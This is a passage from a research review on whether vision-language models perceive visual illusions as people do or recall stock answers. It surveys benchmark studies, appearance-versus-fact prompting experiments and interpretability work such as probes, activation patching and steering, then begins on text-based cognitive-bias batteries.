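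In the controls, GPT-5 still got 100% of the equal plain targets right, so it had not simply started answering "different" to everything. It called equal targets different only when the inducers were present. It may have switched from one memorized fact about illusions, that the lines are equal, to another, that they look unequal, since the instruction to rely on "direct visual perception" could easily be taken as a question about appearance. Or, once it stopped giving the stock answer, the inducers may have distorted its comparison as they do for people. The same two explanations could account for Watanabe's finding that Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually names the human choice when asked which line looks longer.

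Visual aids worked no better than the instruction. When Sun and colleagues drew alignment marks or measuring grids over the size figures, 13 of the 15 models did better on the originals, but 13 did worse on the altered versions. A person would use a grid to measure the lines, but the models seem to have become more confident in the usual answer, or at least to have given it more often.

### Removing the illusion from the picture

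If models recognize a figure and then answer without examining it, one remedy is to make the figure unrecognizable. Entrants in the fifth DataCV Challenge, a 2026 competition based on altered illusions, were asked to improve a model's answers without retraining it. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place entry. It uses software to edit each picture before Claude Opus 4.6 sees it, gives the model a separate prompt for each type of illusion, and takes a majority vote over five answers.

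The software identifies the type of illusion from words in the question and edits the picture accordingly. To compare the orange circles in an Ebbinghaus figure, it deletes everything that is not orange, flips the left half of the picture and lays it over the right half. If the circles differ in size, a ring appears around the smaller one. In the Poggendorff illusion, a bar hides the middle of a diagonal line, and the two visible ends seem not to line up. The software fits a straight line to one end and extends it across the bar, so the model only has to judge whether the extension meets the other end.

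On 630 test pictures, the system scored 98.57% on originals and 82.38% on altered figures, for an average of 90.48%. A sample of 63 pictures allowed a comparison with simpler methods:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 62.75% |
| Four solved examples | 66.67% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.63% |
| General sharpening and contrast | 74.51% |
| The full system | 98.41% |

A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, and Opus 4.6 alone did not score much higher. Zha and colleagues argue that their edits separate the model's vision from its memory and force it to compare the targets directly.

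The improvement doesn't establish this, because all three explanations for the errors predict it. Removing the rings would stop a model from recognizing the Ebbinghaus figure, but it would also keep them from distorting the comparison the way they do in people. A model with weak vision would benefit too, because detecting a ring is much easier than comparing two circles in different places. The software also does much of the visual processing for the model. Zha and colleagues say that their edits do not measure anything, but fitting a line to one end of a Poggendorff figure and extending it comes very close to working out the answer.

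The system is still useful because it shows that a model can answer correctly about these figures if someone converts them into an easier form. But a person has to know in advance which illusion is coming and which edit will remove it. About 60% of the final edits came directly from suggestions that Claude Opus, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3.1 Pro made when Zha and colleagues asked them how to weaken each illusion. Being able to suggest these edits evidently did not keep Opus from making the errors when it answered alone.

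Part of the gain comes from the prompts and voting, which raised accuracy on the full test from 73.10% to 90.48%. For the Müller-Lyer figure, editing gave no significant benefit, so the system uses only a prompt. The prompt names the illusion and tells the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference is "truly dramatic". This makes the model less likely to answer "different", whereas the instruction from Sun and colleagues made GPT-5 more likely to. The prompt works well if the competition's altered lines differ a lot, but it would keep a model from reporting any smaller difference, even one it could detect.

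## Asking how a picture looks and how it is

When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to rely on direct perception, it mostly stopped calling equal targets equal, perhaps because it interpreted the instruction as asking how the targets looked. Researchers can prevent this confusion by asking separately how each picture looks and how it is. The two answers should differ for an illusion and agree for an ordinary picture.

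### Genuine and fake illusions

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked models both how a picture looks and how it is, using 112 pictures of 14 illusions. A quarter of the pictures are genuine illusions, such as an Ebbinghaus figure with two equal red circles. Another quarter are fakes where, for example, the circle that should look bigger really is bigger. The rest are control images. All the pictures show flat shapes, because "Which car is the largest?" about a street scene could refer to size on the page or in the world.

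One prompt was about the figure's actual features, regardless of how it appears, and the other was about how it appears "subjectively to you". Fifty-two people answered the same questions about a sample of the pictures, and the researchers used the most common answer to each question as the human answer. They then dropped the Ponzo illusion because only 28.9% of people saw a difference in their version.

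| Pictures | Answers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | Both right | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Fake illusions | Both right | 14.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake illusions | Only appearance right | 81.0% | 94.1% | 0% |
| Controls for the fakes | Both right | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100% |
| Controls for the fakes | Only appearance right | 38.1% | 88.2% | 0% |

For the models, the last four rows include only figures whose genuine version the model got completely right, which leaves 21 pictures for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5. Two LLaVA-NeXT models scored too low on the genuine illusions to be included in the later tests.

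GPT-4o seemed to understand the genuine illusions better than people did. But on the fake ones, both models nearly always answered as if they were genuine, saying that one circle looks bigger but the two are the same size. Shinozaki and colleagues conclude that the models may be relying on prior knowledge of illusions.

The controls complicate this for Claude 3.5. When it received two targets that differed, with no inducers, it usually answered that they looked different but were actually the same. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that models may lean towards answering "same", but this would not explain why Claude answered the appearance question correctly. The prompts may have caused the error, because telling a model to ignore how a figure appears implies that appearance and fact differ, much as Ullman's phrase "In the following visual illusion" did. Claude also wrongly reported that appearance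 and fact differed for a quarter of the controls with equal targets.

In the fakes, the real difference is also in the same direction as the illusion. A model that has memorized how the famous figure looks will therefore always get the appearance question right, and only the question about fact can reveal that it is relying on memory.

### Colour illusions in realistic scenes

In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) avoided famous figures by building illusions into 19,000 realistic pictures, half of them controls. They drew simple patterns and had an image generator turn them into scenes. For example, two equal patches, one on a lighter background and one on a darker one, might become the walls on either side of a baseball player. A second type of illusion used stripes. For a third, they tinted ordinary photographs until no pixel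 had the original colour, so a uniform could still look red to people even though it contained no red.

Five people from a pool of 241 judged each picture. A picture counted as an illusion if most of the five were wrong about the pixels, and as a control if all five were right. The models had to answer "based on pixel values" or "according to human perception". The second question is about what people see, whereas Shinozaki and colleagues asked how the figure appears to the model itself.

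GPT-4o, Gemini and the open model LLaVA-1.5 barely beat guessing when they compared shades in the control pictures. Mao and colleagues therefore trained several open models on pictures without illusions until the models could do this. The trained models scored above 75% on the controls but much lower on the illusions, and which of the two questions they received made little difference.

The researchers next trained LLaVA to give the pixel answer to pixel questions and the human answer to perception questions. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the share of answers that matched the pixels and the share that matched people's answers.

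| Illusion | Question about | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Pixels | 35.4% / 41.2% | 83.9% / 6.9% |
| Contrast | Human perception | 32.4% / 37.4% | 8.1% / 79.0% |
| Stripes | Pixels | 30.3% / 35.2% | 84.5% / 9.8% |
| Stripes | Human perception | 28.3% / 40.1% | 15.4% / 76.7% |
| Colour filter | Pixels | 20.0% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 24.3% |
| Colour filter | Human perception | 19.8% / 64.6% | 12.1% / 82.3% |

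Mao and colleagues conclude that all the models they studied have human-like biases. For contrast and stripes, the evidence from LLaVA is weak. Those questions had three options, so guessing would match people's answers about a third of the time, and before the training LLaVA matched them only slightly more often. Stronger evidence is that its errors rose under the same conditions as people's, such as when a patch was close in colour to its background.

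The filter results are more convincing, because the model had to name the colour itself and gave the human answer about two-thirds of the time. Complex scenes fooled both people and models more often than pictures of single objects did. This makes sense if both use the rest of the scene to detect the filter and discount it.

Mao and colleagues also trained image classifiers, with no language component, to identify the darker of two rectangles. The classifiers scored above 95% on new pictures without illusions and lower on illusions. The lower scores might reflect a human-like bias, or the classifiers may have failed because they had not trained on illusions and the arrangement was unfamiliar.

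The doubly trained LLaVA is the most useful model for interpreting others because it shows that a model can learn both to predict what people see and to report the pixels, and that the wording of the question can determine which it does. Commercial models have trained on many descriptions of illusions, so they may have learned to do the same without special training.

### The instruction ladder

Watanabe's experiment is much larger and uses newer models. It covers 25 illusions of length, size, angle, shade, colour, missing edges, motion and depth. Each illusion has a normal, a reversed and a control version. Watanabe drew every version four times with different colours, sizes and positions, which gives 300 images.

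Thirteen of the illusions have a two-sided question, such as which of two lines looks longer, and reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side. The other twelve have a yes/no question, such as whether lines look parallel. Their "reversed" version is another form of the same illusion, with the same expected answer.

Watanabe asked about each image in eight ways, which form an "instruction ladder". For the Müller-Lyer figure they are:

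| Rung | What the model is told first | Question |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | The line that usually looks shorter is slightly longer (false) | Which looks longer? |
| 0 | Nothing | Which looks longer? |
| 1 | Not to be fooled by appearances | Which looks longer? |
| 2 | Nothing | Which is actually longer? |
| 3 | The figure is an illusion | Which looks longer? |
| 4 | It is an illusion of length | Which looks longer? |
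| 5 | The illusion's name | Which looks longer? |
| 6 | The lines are the same length (true) | Which looks longer? |

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended thinking. Each rung had three paraphrases, each asked 16 times per image. That makes 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers per setting and 460,800 across all four. The models had to reply with one word, such as "top", "bottom" or "same".

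Simply counting illusion answers would be misleading. On rungs −1 and 6 the question begins "Even so", which encourages a model to pick a side, and a model may also favour one position. For two-sided questions, Watanabe therefore uses a direction measure:

D = n(illusion side) / (n(illusion side) + n(other side))

The counts combine the normal and reversed images and leave out "same" answers. Suppose a model answers "top" 80% of the time and "bottom" 20%, whatever the picture shows. On 100 normal images where the illusion favours the top line, it gives 80 illusion answers and 20 others. On 100 reversed images, where the illusion favours the bottom line, it gives 20 illusion answers and 80 others. D is (80 + 20)/200 = 0.5, the same as for random guessing. A model scores above 0.5 only if its choices follow the inducers.

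D measures the direction of the answers other than "same", not how common those answers are. A model that said "same" 98 times and picked the illusion side twice would score 1, the maximum, so D needs to be read alongside the share of illusion answers.

For yes/no questions, Watanabe takes the share of illusion answers on the illusions and subtracts the share on the controls. A model that answers "yes, it moves" to both scores zero.

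### What the two Claude models answered

| Setting | Illusion answers, question about fact | Illusion answers after hearing the truth | D, neutral question | D after hearing the truth | Illusions with an effect driven by the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
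| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

The D values for Sonnet without thinking are averages of Watanabe's results for the individual illusions. The last column counts effects that were still statistically clear after the model was told the truth.

Sonnet almost never gave the illusion answer when Watanabe asked what was true of the picture, but it usually did when asked how the picture looked. Telling it that the lines were equal did not stop this, and naming the illusion made no difference. Among the appearance questions, only the warning not to be fooled reduced illusion answers.

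Sonnet chose the larger side in at least 99% of the controls that contained a real difference of 10%, so weak vision does not explain its answers. Haiku without thinking did so in 77%, and its D was near 0.5, which means it usually picked a side without following the inducers. Its many illusion answers are therefore poor evidence of an illusion.

Rung −1 included a false statement. On the controls, where the statement named a side at random, Sonnet mostly agreed with it. On the illusions, the models mostly chose the illusion side, contradicting the statement, with D between 0.81 and 0.87. The picture evidently influenced Sonnet more than a claim it would otherwise have tended to accept.

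The models' answers about other figures are clear evidence of recall. For the Fraser spiral, the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, both models reported the usual effect in 94–100% of the control images, in which people should see none. They also reported a triangle in 90–100% of the Kanizsa controls, whose discs face outwards, and Sonnet did so more often than for the real illusion. In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking showed that they named the illusion and its typical answer before they replied.

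For the fifth such figure, the rotating snakes, both models described the control version as rotating, although people see it as still. On the real illusion, Sonnet with thinking gave the correct direction of rotation almost every time (D = 0.99), while Haiku gave the same direction for every picture. So Sonnet's answer that the figure rotates may come from recognizing it, but its answer about the direction depended on the picture.

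Sonnet's failure on the Ponzo illusion is odd, since the illusion is about as famous as the Müller-Lyer. Its D was about 0.5 for the Ponzo and 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer. A model that had memorized "the upper line looks longer" would score about 0.5 on the Ponzo, because that answer is wrong whenever the converging lines point the other way. Other fixed habits would also produce this score.

Watanabe collected no human answers, so the expected direction of each illusion comes from earlier research. Some of the new drawings may affect people weakly or differently. Both models also come from one developer, Anthropic.

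### Illusions that survive knowledge

People also keep seeing an illusion after they learn that it is one. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, Pylyshyn (1999) argues that an early stage of vision, which works out the shapes and surfaces in a scene, is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that a person's beliefs and goals cannot change what it computes in a way that makes sense given their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable, since a good hint leads to a better answer, but learning that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal doesn't make them look equal.

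Pylyshyn opposed a tradition that began with the psychologist Jerome Bruner in the 1940s. Its experiments seemed to show that beliefs and needs affect all of perception, for instance that hungry people are more likely to see food. Pylyshyn replied that knowledge acts before early vision, by directing attention, or after it, when people decide what they are looking at. A commentary, *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), objects that early vision is only one component of perception, and not the one most knowledge-based theories are about.

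On Pylyshyn's view, the assumptions behind an illusion are built into the visual system, so they differ from ordinary knowledge. This fits the Bayesian account if telling a person a fact cannot change the prior.

Sonnet's answers look similar to people's, since it kept reporting the illusion after being told the truth. But people cannot stop seeing an illusion when the question changes from how a figure looks to how it is. Someone who has never seen the figure before and has no ruler will often be wrong about the actual lengths, because they have only a distorted impression to go on. In the study by Shinozaki and colleagues, people's most common answer about the facts was wrong for 37.5% of the genuine illusions. Sonnet gave the illusion answer to fewer than 1% of Watanabe's questions about fact.

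Sonnet could have done this in two ways. It may have compared the targets accurately, without visual distortion, in which case its answers about appearance probably came from knowledge of what people report. Or its comparison may have been distorted as a person's is, and it corrected the answer using knowledge that the targets in such figures are equal. In both cases, some of its answers depend on knowledge about illusions, unless the model has two separate estimates of the same length.

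The ladder cannot rule out a memorized rule either. A model that has learned "lines with outward fins look longer" should repeat it even after being told that the lines are equal, because the two statements are compatible and the rule correctly answers the question of how the lines look. The same persistence is informative in people because they are reporting an impression that they cannot get rid of.

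### An illusion that models cannot name

Models should be less likely to recall an obscure illusion. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure with a short sloping line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right edge. The task is to say which dot the line would hit if it continued. The correct answer is the top dot, but only 6 of 131 people chose it, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. Four VLMs failed to name the figure in 80 attempts, although Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always recognized the Müller-Lyer.

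Five models answered the same questions as the people, counting once from the top and once from the bottom. The score is the average error in dots, from 0 to 10.

| Observer | Average error |
|---|---|
| People | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 7.78 |

Watanabe and colleagues interpret this as a human bias in all five models, but the correct dot is at the end of the column, so every possible error is in the human direction. A model that picked dots at random would average 5, almost exactly what three of the models scored. GPT-5.5 did worse than random, but it may have picked dots roughly level with the circle without extending the line properly. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future experiments put the correct dot in the middle of the column so that models can err in both directions.

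They also tested whether prompting could correct Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answer. Its average answer was 5.45 dots from the top, and naming the illusion or telling it to ignore prior knowledge changed this by no more than 0.25. When they stated the correct answer and asked for the model's own visual estimate, the average fell to 1.35. A person told the correct answer could still report that the line seems to point lower. Qwen mostly repeated the answer it was given, so its error on this test was less persistent than a human illusion.

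### Why the tests seem to disagree

The tests with altered illusions suggested that models recall stock answers, but Watanabe's results suggest that their answers often depend on the picture. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

| Study | Question | Models | Real differences with inducers present? | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullman | Mostly unspecified | Eight, tested in 2024 | Yes | Human-like or not, judged by the researcher |
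| *Vision Language Models are Biased* | Fact | Five, from 2025 | Yes | Accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues | Fact | 15, mostly from 2025 | Yes | Right on two opposite questions |
| Shinozaki and colleagues | Fact and appearance | Four, from 2024 | Yes, in the illusion's direction | Right on fact and appearance |
| Watanabe | Fact and appearance | Two, from 2026 | No | Direction of answers |

The fourth column matters most. Watanabe's pictures with inducers never contain a real difference between the targets, so "same" is always the factually correct answer. A model could get a perfect score by recognizing each figure and recalling that its targets are equal. GPT-5 scored nearly perfectly on the original size illusions of Sun and colleagues, yet it missed almost every real difference in the altered versions. Sonnet's accuracy about the facts could therefore hide the same failure. The 10% differences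 can't rule this out, because they appear only in the controls.

Sun and colleagues never asked how a figure looks. If they had, GPT-5 might well have given the human answer. In the study by Shinozaki and colleagues, GPT-4o kept giving the human answer about appearance and the stock answer about fact. So a single model could produce both sets of results.

Newer models may also be better at comparing targets. But Zha and colleagues' 2026 competition entry still relied partly on editing the illusion out of the picture before the model compared the targets, so Sonnet 5.5 may not notice real differences when inducers are present.

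### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same models pictures with inducers and real differences of many sizes, and asking about both appearance and fact. Suppose the fins make the top line look 10% longer to people, and the top line is always 100 pixels long. The explanations then predict different answers as the bottom line grows:

| Bottom line | "Looks longer", shared processing | "Looks longer", memorized rule | "Is longer", accurate comparison | "Is longer", memorized answer |
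|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | Top | Top | Same | Same |
| 105 pixels | Top | Top | Bottom | Same |
| 110 pixels | Either | Top | Bottom | Same |
| 120 pixels | Bottom | Top | Bottom | Same |

If the model had to choose between the lines, the length at which it picked each one half the time would give the size of its illusion, in the same units as the human measurements. Reversing the fins should shift that length by a similar amount in the opposite direction.

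A model that compared lines accurately could still imitate people's answers if it knew the usual size of the illusion. The experimenters would therefore also need to vary the angle of the fins and test people on the same pictures. A memorized description of the illusion is unlikely to cover the effect of the angle. Watanabe's published drawing code already has settings for fin length and angle, so most of the work would be collecting the answers.

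## Inside the model: is the picture seen and then overruled?

If a model says that a blue banana in a picture is yellow, its image encoder may have lost the colour, leaving the language model to rely on what it learned about bananas in training. Or the colour may have reached the language model, which gave the usual answer anyway. Both failures produce the same reply, so they are hard to tell apart from answers alone. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also examine and change its internal activity.

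### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers its units produce. To test whether a layer encodes the banana's colour, researchers record that layer's activations for many pictures and train the probe to predict the colour from a weighted sum of those activations. If the probe also works on new pictures, the layer contains the colour, or something correlated with it, in an easily extracted form. The model may still not use this information, because later layers may not depend on the weighted sum that the probe found.

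Researchers can test whether a model uses information in its activations by changing those activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two pictures, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a chosen set of numbers to the activations. If the answer changes, the altered activations can affect it, but almost any large disturbance will change some answers. The interpretation therefore depends on what the researchers copied or added, and on whether a random change of the same size has the same effect.

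### Blue bananas

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used both tools on ten open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their main test had 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours. At each layer, they worked out which colour word the model would favour if it had to answer at that point. By the final layer, the worst model favoured the colour in the picture over the object's usual colour for 58% of pictures, compared with 96% for the best model.

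Probes detected the altered colour a tenth of the way through every model, with an AUC above 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The probes were about equally confident on pictures the model got right and pictures it got wrong. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour but fail to use it in their answers. They concede that probes trained on specific colour labels would better test whether the colour itself is encoded.

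Two of their other results are weaker than they look. Across seven models, success correlated strongly with the gap between the two colour words' scores in the final layer (a rank correlation of 0.85) but only weakly with the strength of the encoding (0.20). But they counted a success whenever the true colour had the higher score in the final layer, so the first correlation is almost true by definition.

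The other result comes from patching. When they copied activations from a yellow banana into the run on a blue one, 60–84% of answers switched from the true colour to the usual one. Copying only the image-token activations produced most of this effect, and copying only the text-token activations produced almost none. The models' answers clearly depend on colour information in the image tokens. But the patch replaces the blue information with yellow, so it doesn't show that an expectation overrules blue information that is still present. For the same reason, unsurprisingly, no answers switched from yellow to blue.

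Steering is more relevant because it is meant to correct the errors. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues pushed activations in the direction that separates altered pictures from ordinary ones, which raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models. In the most successful case, it fixed 14 of about 48 errors and caused three new ones. It worked best in early layers and did almost nothing at the depth where the true colour usually overtakes the expected one. If strengthening the picture's signal early can change the answer, the strength of that signal probably matters after all, as the Bayesian account predicts.

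### Five legs in the drawing, four in the answer

An extra leg might be harder for an encoder to preserve than colour. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three small models that almost never count the extra legs in VLMBias correctly. They trained an image generator to redraw pictures using only the image tokens from the language model's final layer. They trained it on ordinary photographs, which would not have taught it to add a fifth leg. Two people counted the legs in the drawings and found the unusual number in 93–98% of them.

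This is strong evidence that the encoder did not lose the leg. But each image token could record a piece of leg in its own part of the picture while nothing in the model represents the number five. The model may therefore have kept the detail but never counted the legs, in which case there was no correct count to overrule. The same could happen with an illusion if the tokens record where each line ends but the model never compares the lengths.

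Li and colleagues also gave six models questions for which the picture and common knowledge suggest different answers. They asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. On average, the models answered correctly both times for only 14.7% of items. On questions about colour and size, they tended to follow the picture even when told to ignore it, so common knowledge does not always override the picture.

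When a sentence stated the same odd fact in place of the picture, the score rose to 43.4%. The models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture only 45.7%, but they ignored either equally well. The comparison favours text, because the sentence gives the answer outright and the picture has to be interpreted. A learned steering vector, used in place of the instructions, raised the picture score from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random vector lowered it to 5.9%, so arbitrary disturbance does not explain the improvement.

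### How many errors come from unused evidence?

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate this. The researchers studied image value tokens, the information about each image patch that the language model stores and uses when processing later words. The picture usually comes before the question, in which case the question can't influence these tokens. For three tasks, the researchers compared a model's answers with answers computed directly from its value tokens, for example by choosing the picture whose tokens were most similar. The last column is calculated from their results.

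| Task | Model wrong | Model wrong but value tokens right | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points on two objects | 64.0% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Matching art styles | 46.2% | 33.3% | 72% |
| Choosing the more similar picture | 20.7% | 18.5% | 89% |

Unused evidence could explain most of the errors on questions about style and similarity, but these questions have only two options, so guessing would also correct half of the errors. Unused evidence explains few of the errors in matching points. Matching points requires precise locations, as comparing two lines does, so it may be the better guide to illusions of length.

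The study also found that some information gets lost. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder is a copy of SigLIP that was trained further along with the language model. The original SigLIP did better than the retrained copy on all six tests of outlining and matching objects. The language model's layers made up the loss on only three of them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, studied attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. When models answered questions about text in documents, receipts and photographs, their deeper layers attended mainly to the region containing the answer, even when the models answered wrongly. Darkening the rest of the picture raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. Telling the models to attend to the evidence changed that share by less than one point.

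Attention shows where a model draws information from, but not what it reads there. A model could attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread a digit. Darkening the background also changes the encoder's input, so the improvement may come partly from better vision. For four of the eight models, including the one that improved most, the researchers had to use a Qwen model's attention to choose the region, so those four results do not show that the models had found the evidence themselves.

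### Training that changes the language model's use of pictures

*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen2.5-VL-3B through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The tasks were two grid puzzles, a card game and a search through simulated rooms. During training, the researchers also asked the model simple questions about the pictures, such as how many holes a frozen lake had, and its accuracy rose by up to about 11 points. Probes on the encoder's output stayed about as accurate as before, while probes on the language model's layers became more accurate.

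| Counting task | Model's answers before training | Encoder probe, throughout | Middle-layer probe, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holes in a frozen lake | 28.9% | 66–69% | 80.6%, 91.7% |
| Boxes in a puzzle | 25.0% | 21–24% | 47.9%, 63.6% |

Before any training, a probe could count the holes in 81% of the pictures, while the model could do so in 29%. But the probes may have done some of the counting themselves, because they were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers and were trained on the counting task.

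The box puzzle also shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. The probe did much better on the middle of the language model than on the encoder's output. Since the language model receives the picture only through the encoder, the information must already have been in the encoder's output, but in a form the probe could not extract.

Reinforcement learning also slightly increased attention to the image tokens. When Zhang and colleagues artificially boosted this attention in the deeper half of the untrained model, accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points. Boosting attention to the text never helped and usually lowered accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues found that directing attention to the parts to be counted moved answers towards the count shown in the picture. Attention therefore explains some of the gain. But the model's middle layers also became better at representing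 the counts, which weakens the claim that training did not teach it to perceive.

### A familiar rule applied to the right picture

A model can also extract the information it needs from a picture and then apply the wrong rule to it. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) showed 14 models pictures of finished board games and asked who had won or lost. Each prompt stated either the standard rule, such as three in a row wins, or its inverse, such as three in a row loses. The boards were the same in both conditions, and guessing would score 50%.

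| Prompt | Standard rule | Inverse rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Made-up labels, "KAP" and "POM" | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| Made-up labels, defined as good and bad outcomes | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| "Winner" and "loser", with the board as text | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| "Winner" and "loser", with step-by-step reasoning | 85.0% | 74.1% |

The gap almost disappeared when the labels had no familiar meaning, and it remained when there was no picture. So the models' expectations about winning caused it, not their vision. But the models also made mistakes reading the boards, answering correctly only about 70% of the time when Alam asked directly who had more pieces or a completed row.

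Alam then turned the VLMBias animals upside down and asked the models to report their legs as "ITEMs". Accuracy rose from 3.6% to 22.2%, although the pictures contained no new information about the legs, so familiarity evidently causes some of these errors. But most answers still gave the usual number, so either the expectation persisted despite these changes or the models could not count the legs.

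### Where the studies disagree

All these studies found errors that are hard to explain by lost detail alone, but they disagree about where in a model to intervene. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had the most success in early layers, Zhang and colleagues had the most in the deeper half, and Alam tested only the last 12 layers. *Seeing or Knowing?* places the choice between picture and knowledge in the middle-to-upper layers. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces failures to combine text and vision to the middle-to-late layers of models that generate text. These findings can all be right if early changes strengthen the evidence and later ones affect how the model uses it.

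The results also appear to conflict on the last token before the answer. Patching it had almost no effect in the blue-banana experiment, where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations between runs with different pictures. Li and colleagues patched it successfully, but they copied activations between runs with different instructions about the same picture. An instruction to trust the picture may be concentrated at the last token, while the picture's contents are spread over many image tokens.

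### From bananas to illusions

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary visual tasks or from pictures that conflict with common knowledge. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested five LLaVA models on a classic perceptual figure, the duck-rabbit, and on newly generated pictures that also change between the two animals when rotated. They examined one of the models in detail.

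For the duck-rabbit picture, some of the model's image tokens supported "bird" and others "rabbit". Erasing the tokens for one animal reduced the probability of that answer to nearly zero. Rotating the picture by a few degrees changed the balance between the tokens, and the answer changed with it. A hint such as "It starts with 'r'" also influenced the answer, but only about 3% of its effect came from changing the information the text tokens took from the image. The hint had almost no effect when the picture clearly showed the other animal, so expectations here helped choose between readings that the picture supported but did not overrule a clear picture. Both readings of the duck-rabbit are correct, so this experiment cannot explain an error about length.

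*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) examines surface slant, which is closer to the geometry of size illusions. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's visual tokens accounted for 83% of the variation in the slant of textured surfaces, but the model could not report the slant without extra training. An encoder can therefore preserve a continuous quantity that the model fails to report.

None of these studies probed a figure like the Müller-Lyer. Researchers could train a probe to estimate the difference in length between two plain lines, then apply it to lines with fins. If the estimates shifted in the direction of the human illusion, the distortion would already be in the activations, as expected under shared processing. If the estimates stayed accurate while the model gave the stock answer, the model would more likely be recalling it. The researchers would then need to change the estimated difference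 inside the model and check whether its answer changed too.

Outside researchers cannot do this with closed models such as Claude and GPT, because their developers do not release the weights. The open models share a basic design and make similar errors despite having different encoders and language models, so closed models may well make them too. But size could matter. In the blue-banana study, larger models usually followed the picture more often, while in *Seeing or Knowing?* the gap between following text and following pictures grew with size.

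Tests of models' answers add only a little to the comparison. In Alam's games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% under the standard rules and 76.4% under the inverse ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better under the inverse rules. In the test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 missed nearly all real differences when the inducers were present. GPT-5 may have had the correct information and not used it, or the inducers may have changed what its encoder passed on. OpenAI could find out which by running probes and interventions on the model.

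## Cognitive-bias batteries in text

The models in Alam's board games misapplied the inverse rule even when the board came as text, so some of a VLM's errors have little to do with vision. A VLM inherits habits of judgment from the language model inside it. Researchers test these habits with batteries, large sets of text-only questions adapted from experiments on human judgment. Training on images could change the habits, so a result from text is only a first guess about how a VLM will behave when someone places an anchor in an image or asks it to choose a product on a web page.

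Most items in a battery have two versions. The control version describes a situation and asks for a decision. The treatment version adds something that should not affect the decision, and the bias score is the difference between the two answers.

### One anchoring item

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a battery that several later studies reuse. In one of its anchoring items, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company setting a budget for promoting a new service on social media. In the control version, the model chooses the manager's allocation from eleven options ranging from 0% to 100%. In the treatment version, it first answers whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

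Suppose a model chooses 50% in the control version and 70% in the treatment version. The score that Malberg and colleagues use most often is:

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the human direction positive. For this item k is −1, so the score is −(50 − 70)/70, or about 0.29. A model whose answer rose from 10% to 30%, also a 20-point shift, would score 0.67. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses items from the same battery but divides the shift by the length of the scale, which gives 0.2 in both cases. The two studies' scores are therefore not comparable.

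The anchor is also less clearly irrelevant than the wheel-of-fortune number in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Someone asked about 87% might reasonably take the number as a hint about what the company has in mind.

### Results from the large batteries

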